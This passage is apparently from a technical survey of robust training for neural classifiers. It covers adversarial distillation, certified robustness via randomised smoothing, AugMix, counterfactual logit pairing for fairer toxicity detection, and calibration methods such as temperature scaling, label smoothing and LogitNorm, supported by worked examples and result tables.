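(AdaAD attacks by making the teacher's and student's predictions on one shared image as different as possible.)

Every distillation method beat plain adversarial training by 2 to 6 points, with equal or better clean accuracy. Testing with AutoAttack makes this much better evidence than defensive distillation ever had. But part of the gain may not come from copying. Squeeze training, the form of adversarial training that produced the teacher, did as well as the original robust distillation when applied directly to ResNet-18 with no teacher. RSLAD beat squeeze training alone by 1.5 points on ResNet-18 and 3.2 on MobileNetV2.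 CGARD's lead over the best earlier method was only about half a point on each network, roughly the sampling error for 10,000 test images, but it also led on CIFAR-100.

### Does the teacher have to be robust?

Goldblum and colleagues also tried their method with an ordinary teacher that had no robustness. The MobileNetV2 student still reached 44.61% accuracy under PGD, about two points below adversarial training, so most of its robustness must have come from the attacks during training.

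Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, got better results with an ordinary teacher. They train the student to match the teacher's clean-image logits on both the clean and the attacked image, using squared distance as the loss. A logit-pairing term also pulls the student's two outputs together. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 86.33% on clean images and 50.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.96% and 47.17% for adversarial training and 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES. The main gain over TRADES is in clean accuracy. Matching logits instead of probabilities raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point, although on CIFAR-100 matching probabilities gave the highest robust accuracy.

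A very robust teacher can make the student less robust. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from several published networks. A teacher with 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 52.21%. Another with 73.71%, among the best on RobustBench, produced a student with 44.07%, below the 46.46% that TRADES reached without a teacher. Some of that loss came late in training, when the second student's accuracy under PGD fell 5.4 points from its peak, so saving an earlier version would have recovered part of it.

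The problem seems to be the teacher's confidence on images that the student cannot learn. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all of them got wrong under attack. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, there were 1,559. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match the teacher's output only by memorising noise, which an attacker can exploit on new images. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features.

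In experiments on real images, students trained with five distillation methods averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher was confident on these images and 50.59% when it was uncertain. The two teachers also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. An experiment in the 2025 paper came closer to isolating it by mixing the true labels into a good teacher's outputs, which made the outputs more confident. As the share of the true label increased, the student's predictions became less stable under attack.

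The 2025 paper's method, SAAD, gives more weight to training images whose attacked copies the teacher is less certain about. With the 73.71% teacher, the student scored 50.34% using SAAD, compared with 44.42% (an average of three runs) using RSLAD. With a suitable teacher, SAAD made almost no difference, scoring 52.69% against 52.55% for the method it builds on. SAAD's 52.69% is slightly above CGARD's 52.46%, but we can't tell from this which method is stronger because the teachers and training set-ups differed.

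### Copying a robust teacher on clean images only

Adversarial training is slow, so it would be convenient to do it once for the teacher and then train many students on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues found that this sometimes works. In their tests it took about 5 hours instead of 41. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under twenty-step PGD:

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | MobileNetV2 student's |
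|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% |

The second row is remarkable because the student was not trained on any attacked images. But the third teacher was slightly more robust than the second, and its student gained almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100, one student had a robust accuracy of 1.30%, compared with its teacher's 28.36%. Even a small change to the loss could remove most of the benefit. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving the ordinary label loss a weight of just 5% cut the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%.

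In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) looked for the part of the teacher's output that accounts for the robustness. One candidate was the size of the logits, which adversarial training reduces. They trained ResNet-18 students on a ResNet-18 teacher's logits for clean images, altered the logits in various ways, and tested the students with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The teacher scored 41.5%.

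| Logits given to the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is strong evidence against using logit squeezing as a substitute for adversarial training. Those students copied logits of exactly the right sizes but had no robustness, because the sizes were assigned to the wrong classes. The third row is more surprising, because correcting the teacher's answers on the roughly one fifth of training images it had misclassified removed the robustness that had survived the shuffling. The student apparently learns from those mistakes which classes look alike to a robust network.

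This may also explain why some teachers fail. Seguin and colleagues found that teachers trained for much longer than 100 passes through the data stayed robust, but their students did not become robust. These teachers had fitted the training images closely and gave them large, confident logits, so a student that saw only those images learned little more than the labels. The WideResNet teacher in the earlier table may have had the same problem, since its student scored 92.49% on clean images, eight points above the teacher.

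### When a student inherits robustness

A sufficient condition follows from comparing logits. Let $u_k(x')$ and $s_k(x')$ be the teacher's and student's logits for class $k$ on an altered image $x'$, and let $y$ be the class the teacher chooses. The teacher's margin is the lead of that class over the strongest other one:

$$m(x') = u_y(x') - \max_{j\ne y} u_j(x')$$

Suppose that every student logit is within $\eta$ of the teacher's. At worst, the student's logit for $y$ is $\eta$ too low and its logit for some rival $j$ is $\eta$ too high, so

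$$s_y(x') - s_j(x') \;\ge\; \big(u_y(x') - \eta\big) - \big(u_j(x') + \eta\big) \;\ge\; m(x') - 2\eta$$

If $m(x') > 2\eta$ for every $x'$ within the budget, the student makes the same decision as the teacher on all of these inputs, including any the teacher gets wrong. The student is therefore robustly correct only where the teacher is.

On the clean cat photograph, the teacher's logits are (5, 2, 1). The margin between the top two is 3, so the student still answers "cat" if each of its logits is off by less than 1.5. If an attack lowers the teacher's logits to (3, 2, 1), the margin falls to 1 and the limit falls to 0.5. An error of 0.8 per logit would not change the student's answer on the clean image, but on the attacked one the student could output (2.2, 2.8, 1) and answer "dog".

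Requiring the student's logits to match the teacher's is stricter than necessary, because adding 10 to all the student's logits would break the match without changing any answer. Subtracting each network's average logit before comparing them removes this problem.

A student network can match its teacher on every training image and still disagree with it on nearby images. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel of a training image by up to 0.03, and let $d$ be the change. The teacher's logits for "cat", "dog" and a third class are (5, 2, 1) for every $d$, while the student's are (5 − 100|d|, 2 + 100|d|, 1). At $d=0$ the logits are identical, so any matching loss is zero. At $d=0.03$ the student's logits are (2, 5, 1), so it predicts "dog" while the teacher still predicts "cat".

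A limit on how fast the student's logits change would rule this out. If no logit can change by more than $L$ times the largest pixel change, and the student is within $\eta_0$ of the teacher on the clean image, the student's margin anywhere in the budget is at least

$$m(x) - 2\eta_0 - 2L\epsilon$$

In the example, $m(x)=3$ and $\eta_0=0$, so the student would be safe if $L$ were below 50, but $L$ is 100. Matching on clean images reduces $\eta_0$ but does not constrain $L$. Matching on more points helps somewhat. When Goldblum and colleagues added flipped and cropped copies of the training images, the robust accuracy of a student trained only on clean images rose from 32.05% to 38.21%.

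Robust distillation comes closer to the condition because it compares outputs on attacked images within the budget. In the method of Goldblum and colleagues, the student's target for an attacked image is the teacher's output on the clean one. If the student's logits stay within $\eta$ of that target throughout the budget, the same derivation requires only that the teacher's margin on the clean image exceed $2\eta$. An ordinary teacher can therefore be good enough, because its response to attacks doesn't matter.

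However, training checks this only at the images that PGD finds. Melis and colleagues note that computing a network's smallest margin over the whole budget is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their method, AD-CERT, therefore combines robust distillation with a second loss. AD-CERT passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the student, layer by layer, to get guaranteed limits on each logit. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. In their tests, provable robust accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher when distilling the teacher's logits than when distilling its internal features.

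## Matching predictions across random noise and image changes

AD-CERT proves robustness by tracking the range of each logit through the network. Randomised smoothing instead takes a vote over the network's predictions on randomly noisy copies of the image, and its guarantee is stronger when those predictions agree. Training the network to make them agree doesn't require searching for the worst copy. The same kind of matching, with other random changes in place of noise, makes predictions more stable when images are blurred or show bad weather, and can stop a text classifier's output from depending on which group a comment mentions.

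### What agreement on random copies guarantees

Suppose training reduces the average divergence between a network's predictions on an image and on its noisy copies to 0.001. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of the copies can have a divergence above 0.1, but an attacker needs only one such copy and can use gradients to find it. This is why matching on random noise gave almost no protection against PGD in the TRADES experiments.

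Matching predictions on randomly altered copies of an image therefore constrains only the network's average behaviour. To establish anything about the worst case, one has to change how the trained network classifies images.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed one, $g$, which returns the answer that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ is present:

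$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer. If it exceeds one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the output of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

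The proof rests on the fact that moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Suppose $f$ answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier with that share would lose the most votes when the cloud moves by $\delta$. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share after the move is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

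A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the votes, while one of length 0.7 could leave it with 45%. This worst-case share reaches one half at the radius $R$. The flat-boundary classifier loses the vote beyond that radius, so nobody can prove a larger one from $p_A$ alone.

The guarantee holds for the $\ell_2$ norm. On CIFAR-10, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget lets an attacker change each of 3,072 input values by up to 8/255, so the change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. A radius of 1.16 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only up to about 5/255.

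Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 more to get a lower bound on $p_A$, and abstains if the bound is not above one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while predicting from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$. An attacker inside the radius may still be able to make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

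*LipNeXt* (2026), which offers a deterministic alternative, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate would take many more samples. The claim about samples looks overstated. With unanimous votes and the same number of samples, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the maximum radius only from $3.8\sigma$ to about $3.6\sigma$, and Cohen and colleagues found certified accuracy fairly insensitive to the allowed error rate. Smoothing's computing time is a more serious objection than its error rate.

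### Making the votes agree

Networks that have never seen heavy noise classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images with the correct labels. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a matching term. For $m$ noisy copies of an image, with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the loss is

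$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[L_{\text{CE}}(p_i,y) + \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_i) + H(\bar p)\big)\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the average prediction is.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of a cat photograph and 0.4 on another, with the rest going to "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.65, but one of the two votes goes to "dog". If the network gave "cat" 0.65 on both copies, the average would be the same and both votes would go to "cat". The vote ignores confidence, so a modest lead on every copy wins more votes than a large lead on only some of them. Jeong and Shin found that their networks had lower and steadier confidence than those trained by other methods.

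The entropy term is needed because a network can also make its predictions match by giving every class the same probability. Without that term, strong matching often pushed predictions close to uniform. Even with it, matching predictions can be wrong. At a very high $\lambda$, some networks had the maximum radius on any input while their accuracy fell to chance.

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. These are Jeong and Shin's results on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against an approximation of the smoothed classifier, and MACER trains directly for a larger certified radius.

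| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| With consistency, $\lambda=10$ | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | about 9 |
| With consistency, $\lambda=20$ | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 |

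The matching term did about as well as SmoothAdv, which trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples, in well under half the training time. SmoothAdv's best settings had also come from a search over hundreds of models. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37% for training with noise alone, 41% with the matching term added and 43% for SmoothAdv. These figures come from 500 images, which is too few to tell whether the last two differ.

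The results also depended on which predictions were matched. Stability training, an earlier method, matches the prediction on each noisy copy to the prediction on the clean image and applies the label loss to the clean image. At radius 0.5 it scored 41.4%, slightly below training on noise alone. Jeong and Shin suggest that the network then has to do well on both clean and noisy images, although the vote uses only noisy ones.

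### Easy images and hard images

Many researchers in this field rank methods by average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly that average favours easy images. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, but only the second change corrects a misclassification.

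Sun and colleagues found that consistency training and its rivals gain on easy images and lose on hard ones. Compared with a stronger baseline, trained on four noisy copies of each image, consistency training at $\sigma=0.5$ lost 4.6 points of accuracy at radius 0, but gained 4.6 at radius 0.5 and 12.2 at radius 1.0. Jeong and Shin's own table, with $\lambda=10$, had shown a loss of 0.9 points and gains of 8.1 and 14.4. Consistency training therefore does help at large radii, but it loses more accuracy at radius 0 than the original comparison suggested. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system trained this way might never learn certain faces.

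To test their diagnosis, they threw out the hard training images, gave more weight to the easy ones and searched for noise that fooled the network. This gave the highest average radius of any method they tested on CIFAR-10.

### Where smoothing stands now

The largest gains since 2020 have come from better networks. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to an off-the-shelf classifier. With no matching term and no further training, this system certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 50% for consistency training. At radius 3, consistency training did better, certifying 17% compared with 13.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about matching itself, because the newer system had more than 850 million parameters and extra training data,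 while the consistency result came from a standard ResNet-50.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses another form of matching. It trains a network to match its internal representations of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it with labels and a consistency term. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy over the diffusion method by 5.3% on average. It also cut the computation for certification by a factor of about 85, because a single network handles both denoising and classification.

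*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses Jeong and Shin's consistency term to train a second smoothed network, which chooses the classifier's noise level for each image. This choice must also be certified, because the system's guarantee holds only within the radius where the choice stays the same. Sun, Mao and Vechev picked the consistency term because it was the fastest competitive option. On ImageNet, the system certified 17.0% of images at radius 2, where a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certifies none, but it certified about four percentage points fewer than the fixed $\sigma$ at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

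These certificates cover classifiers. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the certificates apply most naturally to single components, such as the image encoder, in models that take images and generate text, and certifying the whole system remains difficult.

### AugMix and natural corruption

Fog and sensor noise don't search for a network's weak points, so average behaviour is close to what matters. The difficulty is that the network will meet kinds of corruption it has never trained on. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, train on varied but mild changes and match the predictions across them:

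1. Apply three random chains of simple operations to the image, each with one to three steps such as rotating it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered copy.

If $p_0$ is the prediction on the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions on the copies and $M$ is the average of all three, the loss is

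$$L_{\text{CE}}(p_0,y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

The average of the three terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the cat photograph has logits (5, 2, 1) and its copies have (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1), so that the network takes the second copy for a dog, the divergence is about 0.20. The KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence here can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, so a badly garbled copy can't dominate the loss.

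Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that resembled one of the 15 test corruptions. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. It also lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average error across four network designs fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. Adversarial training lowered it only to 27.2%, and its clean error was 17.3%, compared with 5.1% for AugMix. AugMix also improved calibration.

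Most of this improvement comes from the altered images themselves. The researchers tested each ingredient on one CIFAR network, with these error rates on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations with matching | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains with matching (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

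Matching accounted for 1.9 of the 15.7 points that AugMix gained on CIFAR-10, and 3.9 of the 17.4 points on CIFAR-100. It helped in all four comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but training on the mixed images without matching would still give most of the benefit.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

Matching can also teach a network to ignore a difference that its designers consider irrelevant. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, swaps identity terms in a comment $x$ at random to get $x'$, and penalises the difference between the two logits:

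$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|$$

Here $g$ is the single logit for "toxic". Probabilities of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair adds a penalty of $7.8\lambda$.

They trained on Wikipedia comments using 35 identity terms and held out 12 others. The table gives the average difference in predicted probability between short non-toxic comments from another forum and their swapped versions. "Blindness" replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, and "augmentation" adds swapped comments to the training data with the original label.

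| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda=1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda=5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Unlike in AugMix, the matching term here accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the gap, since adding the swapped comments alone barely changed it. But the effect hardly carried over to new terms. The network had learned almost the same internal representation for all the listed words (their average similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.87), which does little for unlisted words.

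Overall accuracy seemed unaffected, with an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but the paired networks missed more of the toxic comments that mention an identity group. With $\lambda=5$, the network missed 83 of these comments that the standard one had caught, and caught 20 that the standard one had missed. One of the researchers judged that the swap changed the meaning in 27 of the 83. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and a network that treats the two alike will miss it. The gap between groups in how well toxic comments were detected also grew, from 0.082 to 0.112, while the gap for non-toxic comments shrank from 0.084 to 0.041.

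Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by pairing only non-toxic comments, but with $\lambda=1$ the average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the words' representations had converged for all comments. Designers can choose which pairs to train on, but they have much less control over where the resulting invariance applies.

Identity terms are easier to test exhaustively than image noise because they form a short list, so an evaluator can try every single swap in a given comment and find the worst one. The published gaps are averages, which could hide a few pairs with large differences. Even a complete check would not cover terms missing from the list.

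## What output regularisation does to calibration

Logit squeezing and label smoothing failed as defences, but penalties like these can improve calibration, because they lower a network's confidence and most modern networks are too confident. However, a correction applied after training can also improve calibration, and it takes less than a second. Label smoothing also makes confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong, which calibration scores don't measure.

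### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10%.

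A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. This network is right 130 times out of 200, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every prediction a confidence of 65%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) lists alternatives that give large gaps more weight or fit the bins to the data.

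Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that most networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, while a much less accurate five-layer one had 4.85%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse.

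### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to correct miscalibration. After training, one divides all the logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out images. The formula is the same as in distillation, but the network's weights no longer change, so they can't cancel the effect of dividing by $T$.

Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer network's ECE from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet. It roughly halved the ECE on a set of news articles, from 8.02% to 4.11%, and did not improve it on a dataset where it was already below 1%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a matrix, overfitted the held-out images and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%.

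Dividing the logits by any positive $T$, like halving them, keeps their order, so it changes no decision on clean or attacked images. A network's ECE can therefore fall by a factor of more than ten while its robust accuracy against any given set of perturbations does not change.

The result of a particular attack may still change, because $T$ affects the gradients that the attack follows. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that extremely overconfident or underconfident networks can look robust when they are not. Fitting a temperature before the attack was enough to significantly lower the measured robustness of the overconfident networks. It didn't expose the false robustness of the underconfident ones, possibly because scaling up their logits requires a $T$ in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

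A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. Suppose the 200 predictions above come from a two-class task. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers the 90% predictions to 70%, as it should, but it also lowers the 60% predictions to 54%. The ECE falls from 10% to about 3%.

### Matching a uniform distribution

Training penalties try to prevent overconfidence instead of correcting it. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Leaving out constants, cross-entropy with smoothed labels is the same as

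$$L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

so label smoothing is a form of matching in which the target is the same for every image.

The confidence penalty, from *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, giving $L_{\text{CE}} - \beta H(p)$. Since $-H(p)$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ minus a constant, where $u$ is the uniform distribution, the penalty pulls predictions toward uniform as label smoothing does, but with the arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order.

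The order of the distributions in the KL divergence affects how each penalty treats very confident predictions. For the cat photograph with logits (5, 2, 1), $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ is 1.30 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ is 0.82. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the first to 232 but the second only to 1.10, its maximum for three classes. Label smoothing therefore keeps penalising further increases in the logits, while the confidence penalty levels off.

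Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling. These are the calibration errors:

| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Ordinary training, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Label smoothing greatly improved calibration, but temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks without retraining. Müller and colleagues had not tuned the smoothing factor much on ImageNet. Smoothing also improved translations, as measured by a standard quality score, and temperature scaling could not reproduce that gain.

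The amount of smoothing is also hard to get right. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) varied the smoothing factor on Tiny ImageNet. The ECE was 3.73% without smoothing, 3.17% at a factor of 0.05, 6.53% at 0.1 and 18.04% at 0.3, while accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%.

The amounts of regularisation that looked best as a defence were far higher. The heavily smoothed CIFAR-10 network that Fu and colleagues attacked had such small logits that its confidence could hardly exceed 20%, even though it classified about 95% of clean images correctly. That implies an ECE of about 75%. A temperature well below 1 could correct much of this.

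### A margin on the logits

Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing and the confidence penalty share a flaw. Both always push all the logits towards equality, even when the network isn't overconfident. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises only gaps larger than a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big)$$

With $m=6$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the values used for CIFAR-10, logits of (5, 2, 1) incur no penalty because their gaps from the largest logit, 3 and 4, are below $m$. Logits of (10, 2, 1) have gaps of 8 and 9, which exceed $m$ by 2 and 3, so the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5.

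The table gives calibration errors from their experiments. The bird dataset has 200 species, and the last row is a text classification task.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Margin | Ordinary training, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73% | 4.00% | 3.17% | 1.64% | 1.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97% | 4.68% | 2.20% | 1.62% | 2.01% |
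| Birds, ResNet-101 | 6.75% | 5.55% | 5.16% | 2.78% | 2.00% |
| Newsgroup posts | 22.75% | 22.97% | 8.07% | 5.40% | 3.01% |

The confidence penalty made little difference and twice made calibration slightly worse. Label smoothing always improved calibration, but ordinary training with temperature scaling did better in every comparison. The margin method beat temperature scaling on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 (a calibration error of 1.16% against 2.34% with a ResNet-50), but did worse on the other two datasets.

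Adding temperature scaling to the margin method gave 1.72% on birds and 2.09% on newsgroup posts, the lowest figures for those datasets. The margin penalty therefore improves calibration without reducing accuracy, but temperature scaling alone, which fits one number after training, gives most of the benefit.

### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, remove the reward for large logits altogether. During training, their method (LogitNorm) divides the logits by their own length and by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

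$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

The logits (5, 2, 1) have a length of 5.48. Dividing them by this length and by $\tau=0.04$, the value used for CIFAR-10, gives (22.8, 9.1, 4.6). The logits (10, 4, 2) give the same result, so the network can't lower its loss by scaling up its logits. Under logit squeezing, scaling them up can still lower the cross-entropy, and the penalty has to counteract this.

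The constant $\tau$ has to be small, because at $\tau=1$ with ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 0.80 even for a perfect answer, which makes training difficult.

After training with LogitNorm, Wei and colleagues compute confidence from the unnormalised logits. Their main aim was to detect unfamiliar inputs. When they set a detector to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, the share of unfamiliar images it let through fell from 49.52% to 15.65%. They also report better calibration, but only when they also use temperature scaling, so LogitNorm doesn't replace it.

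### Calibration on changed images

Temperature scaling fits $T$ to held-out images that resemble the training data, and the same $T$ may be wrong for blurred or otherwise changed images. This weakness might favour training methods. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened as the data became less like the training set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that label smoothing and their own method had not been tested much under such conditions.

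AugMix does better on calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its calibration was the best at the time and held up as the data shifted. As with its gain in accuracy, the matching term may account for only part of this improvement.

### Knowing when to abstain

Many systems use confidence to decide when to hand over to a person. A medical system might refer its least certain diagnoses to a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification and measure its coverage, the share of predictions the system accepts, and its risk, the error rate among those predictions. It depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

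Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 images right, with a confidence of 99% on its right answers and 95% on its wrong ones. It is overconfident, with an ECE of about 9%, but a threshold of 97% would reject every error. Now suppose smoothing lowers the confidence to 90% on the right answers and 91% on the wrong ones. The ECE is then almost zero, but any threshold that rejects the wrong answers also rejects all the right ones.

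Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a milder version of this in real networks. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and one to label every pixel of street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the system accepted every prediction, but it consistently made the networks worse at choosing when to abstain, and more smoothing made them worse still. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the ordinary network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

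The harm was greater on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, 9,088 in all.

| Smoothing factor | Errors among accepted predictions | Error rate on photographs | Error rate on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 470 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 774 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
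| 0.3 | 905 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

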